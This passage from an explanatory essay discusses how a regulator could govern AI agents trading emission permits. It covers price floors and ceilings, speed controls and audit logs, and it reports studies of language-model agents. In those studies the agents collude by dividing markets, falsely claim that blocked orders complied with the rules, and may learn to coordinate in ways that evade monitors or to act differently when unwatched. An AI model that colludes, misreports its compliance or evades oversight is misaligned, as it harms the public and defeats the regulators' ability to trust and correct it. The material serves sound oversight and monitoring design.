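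Drawing the boundaries is harder. A plant outside the valley may be upwind of it, so its units might have to count towards the valley's total on some days. RECLAIM had a coastal and an inland zone, and restricted the use of inland credits on the coast because the wind usually blows inland. Smaller zones protect residents more precisely, but each contains fewer plants, which makes it easier for the plants' agents to hold down the price together.

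The agency also has to count the right pollutants. *Do environmental markets cause environmental injustice?* estimates that California's carbon market reduced greenhouse gases, nitrogen oxides and fine particles by 3–9% a year at the industrial facilities in its sample. A deal that let one plant emit more carbon dioxide could likewise increase the fine particles around it, and an agency that counted only carbon dioxide would miss the increase.

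### Floors and ceilings on the price

A cap fixes the quantity but lets the price go anywhere, while a fixed price does the reverse. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when a regulator doesn't know exactly how much firms would gain from emitting. Let c be how quickly the value of an extra unit to the firms falls as they emit more, b how quickly the harm per unit rises, and σ² the variance of the regulator's error about the firms' gains. The average advantage of a price over a cap is then:

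σ²(c − b)/(2c²)

A price is therefore better than a cap if the harm per unit rises slowly, and worse if it rises steeply. For the 40 plants, the harm per unit is constant below and above 600 units, which favours a price, but it jumps at 600, which favours a cap.

Marc Roberts and Michael Spence showed in 1976 that a regulator can combine the two. Firms hold a limited number of permits, but they can exceed them by paying a fixed fee per unit, and they receive a fixed subsidy for each permit they don't use. No firm would pay more for a permit than the fee or sell one for less than the subsidy, so the fee sets a ceiling on the price and the subsidy sets a floor. For the 40 plants, the agency would offer up to 600 units at no less than $40 each and sell extra units to anyone willing to pay $90.

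| Half-hour | Each plant's gain from x units | Surplus with the cap alone | Surplus with a floor and ceiling | Units with a floor and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 60x − x² | $3,000 | $4,000 | 400 |
| Ordinary | 100x − x² | $27,000 | $27,000 | 600 |
| Heatwave | 180x − x² | $75,000 | $111,000 | 1,800 |

In the quiet half-hour, the floor stops plants from using permission that is worth less to them than the harm it does. In the heatwave, the ceiling lets them produce much more power and pay for the damage. This assumes that harm stays at $90 a unit up to 1,800 units. If the air becomes dangerous at 1,500, the agency needs an absolute cap there, however much the plants would pay.

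Like the legal minimum discussed earlier, a floor also protects a regulator whose agent negotiates badly, and it reduces what firms can gain by jointly refusing to pay more.

California and Québec run a joint carbon market with a similar design. Each allowance lets its holder emit one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, and the rules change as the price of allowances rises.

| Price of an allowance in 2026 | What the rules provide |
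|---|---|
| $27.94 | The lowest price at which the joint auctions sell allowances |
| $65.31 | California offers firms extra allowances from a reserve (66.8 million in September) |
| $83.92 | California offers more from the reserve (89.5 million in September) |
| $102.52 | California sells firms whatever they still need to comply |

S&P Global's *ET Highlights* (2026) reports that February's auction settled exactly at the price floor, partly because it included allowances left unsold at an earlier auction. By November the price had risen to $32.88, according to Ministère de l'Environnement's *Results of the November 18, 2026 Québec and California Carbon Markets Auction* (2026). That is still well below the upper limits. Under the *Reserve Sale Notice* (2026) from CARB, California's air regulator, most reserve sales take place only if the previous quarter's auction price reached about $39,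 which is 60% of the lowest reserve price.

A reserve can run out, so on its own it only slows a rise in prices. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market for power plants in the north-eastern United States, has a reserve of extra allowances equal to 10% of its annual cap, which it releases when the auction price exceeds $18.22. RGGI's *Market Activity Statement* (May 2026) acknowledged that futures prices were above the levels that release extra allowances. Futures prices reflect expectations as well as current shortages, and the states estimated that firms already held about 60 million surplus allowances. From 2027 the scheme will have two reserves of 11.75 million allowances each, released at $19.50 and $29.25, and a $9 price floor, according to Resources' *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative Will See Improvements*.

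RECLAIM shows what can happen without an effective ceiling. During California's electricity crisis, power plants ran harder and needed more credits, and firms couldn't save credits from earlier years. The price rose from about $2,000 a ton in January 2000 to more than $120,000 in March 2001. Fowlie and colleagues cite evidence that some power producers deliberately overpaid for credits to push up the price of electricity. An agency's agent would have struggled to recognise that tactic, because a high offer for permission to emit normally looks favourable.

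Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, propose setting the price only once everyone can see the total outcome. Each firm would pay that price on the difference between its own quantity and the average. If the average is 15 units and the price turns out to be $90, a plant that emitted 20 pays $450 and one that emitted 10 receives $450. In their model, this achieves the best result possible given that each firm keeps its information to itself. But the payments cancel out, so residents receive no payment. The scheme also relies on firms having different information about what the total will be, so its advantage would shrink if all their agents used the same model and made the same forecast.

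### When agents move together

Agents can also cause harm by reacting to each other too quickly. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Reid and colleagues put the temporary loss at roughly $1 trillion.

According to an investigation by two US regulators, a mutual fund company started a program to sell stock-index futures worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to each other, which increased the volume and so made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The exchange's software then paused futures trading for five seconds, and the price soon began to recover.

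The cause is still disputed. US authorities later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but researchers disagree about how much they mattered. Either way, automated traders were responding to misleading signs of demand. A regulator's agent could make a similar mistake by treating a flood of requests as proof of a shortage and relaxing its terms, which would attract more requests.

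Agents can move together without reacting to each other. In the earlier example, a trading firm's $6 million of collateral would cover a 20% fall in the value of an extra $30 million of positions. Suppose 50 firms get the same deal at 11 a.m. because their agents share a model and read the same forecast, much as batteries with the same autobidder adjust their bids together. The firms add $1.5 billion of positions in the same asset. If bad news makes them all sell at once and the price falls by 35%, they lose $525 million on those positions, but the collateral covers only $300 million.

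Each of those 50 deals looked safe because the regulator's agent assumed that the firm could sell without moving the price. A regulator that runs 50 copies of one agent will repeat that mistake 50 times. Keeping a running total of the increase in each asset across all the deals would limit the damage. The regulator could also demand more collateral as the total grows, such as 20% for the first $300 million of extra positions and 40% after that.

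Financial markets already use several controls on speed, which a regulator could adapt.

| Control | In a financial market | For emission deals |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade check | Blocks an order that is too large or priced absurdly | Tests each deal against the caps and minimum price |
| Rate limit | Restricts how many orders a firm can send per second | Restricts how many requests a plant can make per half-hour |
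| Trading pause | Stops all trading for a set time after a sharp move | Stops new deals if requests or sales suddenly jump |
| Stop function | Cancels all of a firm's open orders at once | Withdraws all offers that nobody has accepted yet |

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders automatically before sending them. The checks must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits and orders that appear to be mistakes. With narrow exceptions, the broker has to keep direct and exclusive control of the checks, so a customer can't loosen them. A regulator's counter likewise needs to be outside the control of the agents it restricts.

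A limit can fail to contain losses, as it did at Knight Capital, a large American broker. On 1 August 2012, the firm's faulty software sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The account that took on the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The Commission fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

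The EU's MiFID II, in force since 2018, covers emission allowances as well as shares and other financial instruments. Firms that trade by algorithm must have pre-trade limits on price, size and the number of messages, and a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. Trading venues must be able to slow the flow of orders and halt trading. A power company that buys allowances for its own use can be exempt from most of the directive, but the main rules on algorithms still apply if it trades directly on a regulated market.

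A 2024 amendment to REMIT, the EU regulation on wholesale energy markets, extended similar duties to algorithmic trading in electricity and gas. Firms must have effective risk controls, suitable trading limits and safeguards against erroneous orders, and must tell their national regulator and the EU's energy agency that they use algorithmic trading. Private negotiations with a regulator over a permit would probably fall outside both sets of rules, so that regulator would have to write equivalent controls into its own programme.

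Reid and colleagues also recommend delays between an agent's decision and its effect, and responses that escalate from slowing agents down to pausing the whole system. They want to hide the level of activity that triggers a response so that agents can't exploit it. That conflicts with a plant's need to know whether its permission is valid. The agency could resolve this by publishing the caps but not the level that triggers a pause, although agents might work out that level after a few pauses.

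A stop function for emission deals should normally block new deals but let existing ones run to the end of the half-hour. If each of the 40 plants is using its permission to generate an extra 20 megawatts, cancelling every deal at once could take 800 megawatts off the grid within minutes, about the output of a large power station. The agency should cancel existing deals early only if the pollution has become an emergency.

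### What applies when bargaining stops

A default rule sets in advance how much plants may emit if a pause or a fault stops the negotiations. The simplest default returns every plant to its old limit, which is safe for the air but could cause blackouts in a heatwave. A default that lifted the limit would keep the power on but give plants a reason to halt the negotiations, for instance by flooding the agency with requests.

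The agency could instead let each plant buy up to 15 units at $90 each without negotiating. Then 40 plants could buy at most 600 units in total, even if the counter had failed. In an ordinary half-hour, a plant would buy five units at that price and gain $25. If a negotiated deal under the cap split the gains equally, the plant would pay $937.50 for 15 units and gain $337.50, so it has no reason to provoke a stop. The agency has no reason to either, since the public would gain $250 from each plant under this default and $337.50 under the deal.

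If the default also applies whenever two agents fail to agree, it becomes their fallback and changes the price. The default is worth $275 to the two sides together, and the deal is worth $675. If they split the $400 difference equally, the plant is left with $225, so its payment rises to $1,050. An agency that chooses a default for emergencies may therefore also be deciding who gains from ordinary deals.

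RECLAIM's managers had to improvise a default. In May 2001, they took 14 power producers out of the market and charged them $15,000 for every ton above their allocation. That was far less than the recent price of credits but several times the price before the crisis. The producers also had to install the best available pollution controls by the end of 2004, so they couldn't just keep paying the fee. They returned to the market in 2007. The managers had stepped in more than a year after prices began to climb, which would be far too late for agents that trade every half-hour.

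### Limits that are too tight

For the 40 plants in an ordinary half-hour, setting every limit well below the point where harm increases, as a cautious agency might, would cost more than setting every limit too high by the same amount.

| Cap | Units for each plant | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10 | $20,000 |
| 600 | 15 | $27,000 |
| 800 | 20 | $22,000 |
| None | 30 | $6,000 |

These figures leave out what people would lose in a blackout, which would add to the cost of a tight cap. They also leave out the possibility that the agency has underestimated the harm, which would favour a tighter cap. The agency should therefore base its safety margin on how uncertain it is about both the blackout losses and the harm, and not assume that the lower cap is always the cautious choice.

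Authorities may also abandon a limit that is too tight. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and ended trading for the day if it fell 7%. The market hit both thresholds on the first day. Three days later, it closed after less than half an hour of trading, and the authorities suspended the rule that evening. Many investors had probably rushed to sell before the market shut, which made the fall worse.

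An agency could look for such problems by testing its limits against past heatwaves and market shocks before any agent starts trading. It should also name the official who may raise a cap in an emergency, and state by how much and for how long, so that plants don't expect a waiver in every heatwave.

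## Watching the negotiations and enforcing the rules

A hard limit stops any deal that breaks it, but not a bad deal that stays within it. For example, the regulator's agent might sell 30 units for $1,201 every half-hour, or the agents of two plants might both refuse to offer more than $1,250. A limit on sales also doesn't stop a plant from emitting more than it bought the right to emit. To deal with these problems, the agency has to keep good records, check them and be able to punish firms.

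### One deal, from identity check to rule change

If a plant's agent wants to buy 30 extra units, it has to prove which plant it acts for, using a cryptographic key that the agency has registered to that plant. The agency's platform then looks up what the plant has authorised the agent to do.

The platform should check an agent's authority again just before the deal closes. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit during the negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

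Each agent signs its offers with its key, so its principal can't later deny that the agent made them. A signature doesn't prove that the claims in an offer are true. The platform stores the offers in a log, along with the harm estimate, the weather forecast, the agents' stated reasons and the version of the rules in force. The log should be tamper-evident, meaning that anyone who checks it can tell if someone has altered an old entry.

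Before a deal takes effect, both agents confirm its terms in a fixed format. Otherwise, one agent might take "deadline" to mean the end of the half-hour and the other the time when payment is due. Ordinary programs then check the deal against the caps and the minimum price. Both steps can happen within seconds, so the platform can do them for every deal.

The remaining steps need people. Reviewers examine a sample of deals the next day, and the agency warns, fines or suspends a firm that has broken the rules. The firm can appeal to someone who took no part in the decision. Reid and colleagues recommend that the participants agree beforehand on who will settle disputes, what will count as evidence and how long a party has to cancel a deal. They also suggest a clearance period in which a principal can still undo its agent's deal. That would work for the payment, which the platform could hold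 for a day, but not for the emissions.

If reviewers keep finding the same problem, the agency revises the rules. Because the log shows which version applied to each deal, a firm can't face a fine for something the rules allowed when the deal was made.

### Which controls belong to the firm

Reid and colleagues divide agent systems by how much governance the participants share. A single organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may accept common rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no common rules. A regulator's market would be the second kind, where each firm controls its own agent and a shared framework governs the exchanges between agents. The framework consists of a platform on which the agents deal and an agreement that binds the firms.

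| Task | Firm | Shared agreement | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Limits its agent's powers and approves risky deals | Defines terms such as "authorise payment" | Verifies which firm an agent acts for |
| Records | Signs the record of its agent's actions | Requires firms to report incidents to each other | Keeps the shared log |
| Collusion | Monitors its agent's messages and reasoning | Makes this monitoring compulsory | Looks for suspicious patterns across firms |
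| Testing | Tests its agent against simulated counterparts | Requires firms to join shared tests | Provides a place to run them |

A firm has its own reasons to stop its agent from overspending, but it profits if the agent colludes. Reid and colleagues therefore want the agreement to require monitoring for collusion. Even then, the firm would be looking for evidence against itself, so the agency should rely more on evidence from the platform. Reid and colleagues also warn against training an agent to avoid suspicious messages, because the agent may learn to coordinate in ways that are harder to detect.

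The framework is useful for spotting tasks that nobody has taken on, but it doesn't measure how well the controls work. Also, the industry representatives Reid and colleagues consulted rarely used connected agents.

### Fines in a simulated market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether enforcing a rule against collusion works better than telling agents about it. In each run, two language models acted as firms selling the same two products. Every round, each firm decided how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total, and a product's price fell as the firms made more of it. Economists call this Cournot competition. The set-up follows an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which one firm could make the first product for $40 a unit and the second for $50, and the other firm's costs were reversed.

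The firms couldn't talk to each other, but they could collude by dividing the market, with each leaving one product to its rival. The researchers compared every run with the game's competitive equilibrium, in which each firm chooses its most profitable output given the other's. They scored collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) by how much more the firms specialised, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than in that equilibrium.

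Researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings. In one, the firms had no rules against collusion. In another, their instructions included a notice that prohibited collusion and market division and warned that someone might be monitoring them.

The last condition added enforcement, based on a public file that the researchers call a governance graph. It lists every status that a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts in good standing and can receive a warning, then a fine, then a suspension, and there are also routes back. Two programs apply the graph:

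- The Oracle turns market results into cases. It is ordinary software, not a language model, and it opens a case when, for example, one firm dominates a product or both firms sharply change their output in the same direction.
- The Controller applies the sanctions. It can make only the moves that the graph lists, and it records each one in a log.

Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm couldn't produce anything for several rounds. Firms could earn credits towards lower fines by behaving well for two rounds. Every round, they received a notice of their status and how to improve it.

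| Condition | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% of runs | 71.1% | 3.10 |
| Written prohibition | 44.4% | 68.9% | 3.02 |
| Enforced sanctions | 5.6% | 24.4% | 1.82 |

Enforcement lowered the average score in all six pairings. The written prohibition had no reliable effect. It reduced the score from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, but with GPT-5 Mini the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

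Reading the rules wasn't enough to make the agents obey them. The Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and acted against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs. It also refused 244 requests for a suspension because the suspicious behaviour hadn't lasted long enough.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result with a standard condition for deterrence. Collusion doesn't pay when p × S is at least as large as the extra profit from colluding, where p is the chance that the authority detects the collusion and acts on it, and S is what the firm then loses. Meeting this condition deters even an agent that pursues only profit.

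### What the experiment can't show

The researchers' score overlaps with what their enforcement targeted. The Oracle looked for specialisation and dominance, and firms received notices to "diversify across commodities", which directly lowers the score. The written prohibition also mentioned specialisation, but firms under it didn't each get fresh advice every round. No group received the notices without the fines, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the fines.

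A high score doesn't necessarily mean high prices either. Lin and colleagues found that firms often settled on about 80 units of the product they made more cheaply and 5 of the other. Given the demand in that experiment, each product would then sell for $57.50, below the competitive equilibrium price of $63.33, and each firm would make slightly less profit than in that equilibrium. Yet the new scoring system would class this as severe collusion, because the firms specialise so much. Total profits did fall under enforcement, from about $79,800 to $66,800 a run, but the fines may explain much of that.

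Two firms selling two products are also much easier to watch than 40 plants with secret costs. The researchers tuned the sanctions in trial runs before fixing them for the main experiment, and an agency would have to do the same for its own market. They acknowledge that agents might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds. The experiment is good evidence that a written prohibition isn't enough, but weaker evidence that these sanctions would protect the public.

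Their system also has no appeals process. A firm the Oracle wrongly accuses can wait for the sanction to expire or change its behaviour, but it can't argue that it did nothing wrong. An agency could let software issue warnings and leave fines to an official, who would at least have to hear the firm's side.

### Agents that claim to comply

An agent's explanation is poor evidence of whether it followed the rules. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a stock market where language models traded with $100,000 over ten days. Ordinary software checked each order against rules, such as limits on price changes and on short selling, before executing it.

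In one case, a share had risen 15.4% in a market that allowed daily moves of only 10%. The agent, which ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote that the price was far outside the limit. It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and wrote that its order complied with all the rules, but the software blocked the sale.

The researchers also tested newer models, and the software rejected an average of 8.9% of GPT-6 Astra's orders, 11.5% of Claude Fable's and 18.9% of Kimi K3's. Astra's figure is low partly because it placed no orders in over 40% of its sessions, and those sessions counted as having no rejections. Some orders failed because of details the agents couldn't see, such as how many shares they had bought that day. When Astra and Claude Fable received those details, their rejection rates were still 7.8% and 12.3%, although that comparison used fewer sessions.

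Luo and colleagues also used four language models as monitors. The models had to decide whether each of 900 marked records belonged to one of five kinds of market manipulation, such as placing large orders and then cancelling them. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of bad records that a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, ranged from 60.6% to 70.9%. Kimi K3 caught 92% of the bad records, but about 40% of its alarms were false.

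A simple statistical classifier scored 89.2%, but it had learned from 900 labelled examples of the same kinds of manipulation, while the language models had none. A regulator would rarely have so many examples, and a classifier might miss a trick that wasn't among them. But a set of hand-written rules scored 70.0%, about as well as the best language models.

Another test is closer to the job of a regulator's reviewer. The monitors judged 128 orders that the software had rejected and 128 that it had accepted. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of the rejected orders when it saw only the rules, the account and the order. When it also saw the trader's reasons, it approved 19. With instructions to check each requirement explicitly, it approved 2. It didn't reject any valid orders in these three tests. Neither the reasons nor the instructions clearly affected the other three monitors, so this may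 be a weakness of one model.

The agency should first check a deal without looking at the agent's reasons for it. A program can test whether a plant paid at least $40 a unit, and a reviewer can form a view from the offers and measurements before reading the reasons. The reasons are still useful afterwards, for instance if a court wants to know why the agency agreed to the deal.

### Detecting plants that hold back power

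Some breaches don't appear in any single offer. A firm can withhold capacity by keeping a plant switched off or pricing its power too high to sell, and then profit from the shortage. Proz and Huber (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, tried to detect withholding in data from two Italian cases.

In 2010, three companies near Naples owned the only four generating units that could balance the local grid on Sundays and holidays. They deliberately priced themselves out of the market for the next day's power. The grid operator then had to pay at least one of them to start up at short notice, and they took turns collecting the payment. The average price was two and a half times what they would have got in the ordinary market. In 2016, two companies around Brindisi withheld power, and the operator's balancing costs rose by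 €320 million from the previous year.

Proz and Huber combined five statistical methods to tell hours with collusion from hours without it. The methods used the spread and pattern of start-up prices and four new measures of how much power firms had offered and sold the day before. The researchers trained the methods on three-quarters of the hours and tested them on the rest.

Across the two cases, the method misclassified 10.7% of the hours when the start-up prices came only from the suspected units, and 1.5% when they came from every supplier in the zone. With the smaller data set, the error rate for the Naples case alone was 21%, based on only 37 usable hours. The new withholding measures cut the combined error from 13.6% to 10.7% with the smaller data set, but with the full data they did not reduce it, and on their own they misclassified 13% of the hours.

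The method would probably do worse in practice than these figures suggest. The test hours came from the same two episodes as the training hours, and all the honest hours came from after the collusion had ended, so the method could have learned to recognise the season instead of the collusion. Proz and Huber warn that it may fit these two cases too closely. They report only overall error rates, so it isn't clear how many of the mistakes were missed collusion and how many were false alarms.

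### How many deals people can review

If each of the 40 plants in the earlier example made a deal every five minutes, there would be 11,520 deals a day. Spending ten minutes reviewing each one would take 240 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. A random 2% sample would be only about 230 deals a day, or 38 hours of work. That would take about five reviewers a day, or a staff of nearly seven if each works five days a week.

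Suppose 1% of the deals are bad, or about 115 a day. The sample would include two or three of them on average and has about a 90% chance of including at least one. If reviewers recognise a bad deal only half the time, the chance of catching at least one falls to 68%. If only 0.1% of deals are bad, even perfect reviewers would find any on only about one day in five.

Such a low detection rate requires large fines. In an earlier example, a plant gained $111 by emitting three units more than it had bought and hiding them. If the 2% sample is the only way to discover this, the fine has to be at least $5,550 to deter the plant. If reviewers miss half of the violations in the sample, the fine has to be at least $11,100. A court might consider that excessive for three units of pollution, so the agency may need to check more often instead.

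Software could help by choosing which deals people examine, but this is difficult when breaches are rare. Proz and Huber's data contained equal numbers of honest and collusive hours, but suppose only 1% of the deals in a market are bad, and a detector correctly judges 98% of both good and bad deals. It would catch 113 of the 115 bad deals each day, but it would also flag 228 good ones. Two-thirds of its alarms would be false, and reviewing all 341 would take 57 hours, longer than the random sample takes.

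The extra work would still be worthwhile because the reviewers would see nearly all the bad deals. A real detector would probably do worse, especially once firms' agents adapted to it, so the agency should keep part of the sample random. Agents can't learn to avoid random checks, and the results let the agency estimate how many bad deals the detector misses.

Reviewers also need to see deals together. An offer of $1,250 for 30 units could come from a colluding plant or from one that can't pay more. A reviewer would be more likely to tell which after comparing it with a day of offers from neighbouring plants.

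The agency could secretly add bad deals to its reviewers' queue to find out how often they recognise them. Airports test security staff similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Without such a test, an agency that finds no bad deals can't tell whether its agents are behaving well or its reviewers are missing the bad deals.

### Who checks the regulator's agent

The agency's own agent needs as much scrutiny as the firms' agents, but the agency may be reluctant to provide it. Evidence that its agent keeps accepting $1,250 for permission worth $2,100 would embarrass the agency. If the agency keeps the payments, it also has a reason to overlook an agent that sells too much.

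Reid and colleagues treat a platform that brings its own agents as another participant. A regulator with its own agent would have to follow the same rules on identity and records as the firms. But it would also write the rules, run the log and decide whom to punish, so someone else should also check its agent.

American electricity markets offer a partial precedent. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) requires each market operator to have a market monitor, who generally reports to the operator's board rather than its managers. The monitor must alert FERC to suspected misconduct by the operator as well as by the firms. An emissions agency could have a similar auditor, appointed by the legislature or a court. The auditor would receive a copy of the log as the platform writes it, so the agency couldn't quietly delete the record of a bad deal.

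The auditor would have trouble judging the price of a real deal, because only the plant knows its own profit. The auditor could instead test the agency's agent with fictitious plants. If the auditor invents a plant that would gain $2,100 from 30 units, and the agent keeps selling to it for about $1,250, the agent is a weak negotiator. The platform would have to not count these purchases toward the cap, and the agent must not be able to tell them from real ones.

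Reid and colleagues also suggest testing whether an agent behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching. The auditor could run the same negotiation twice, telling the agent in only one run that someone is monitoring it. Any auditing software should preferably use a different model from the agency's agent, since two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

### What to publish and when

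Residents can't challenge deals they never hear about, and outside researchers can't study them. Proz and Huber could do their work only because Italy's market operator publishes individual bids. But publishing doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a problem. The companies near Naples escaped detection until someone sent an anonymous tip, so an agency should also give insiders a safe way to report what they know.

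Prompt publication would also make collusion easier, as described earlier, and publishing only totals doesn't always prevent this. If an area has only two plants, each can subtract its own purchases from the total to find what the other bought.

Sanctions can themselves give rivals information about each other. In the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, each firm's notice included the other's status, such as "Clear" or "Penalised". Collusion still fell, but in another market an agent might use the status to work out what its rival had done.

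Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also make their rules public. An agency should likewise tell plants what counts as a breach and what the penalty is, but it can keep secret which deals reviewers will examine and what levels trigger a pause.

| Information | When the auditor sees it | When firms and the public see it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, caps and penalties | Before trading | Before trading |
| Total units sold in an area | Immediately | The next day, or later if the area has few plants |
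| Individual deals and sanctions | Immediately | After several months |
| Levels that trigger a review or pause | Before trading | After the agency has replaced them |

Residents would have to trust the agency not to alter the deals before publishing them. The agency can reduce the need for that trust by publishing a digital fingerprint of each day's log that evening. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and it reveals nothing useful about the deals. When the full log comes out months later, anyone can compute the code again, and if the two codes differ, someone has changed the file.

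Residents would take months to discover a problem themselves, so the auditor should be able to announce a serious one immediately and suspend the agency's agent without the agency's permission.
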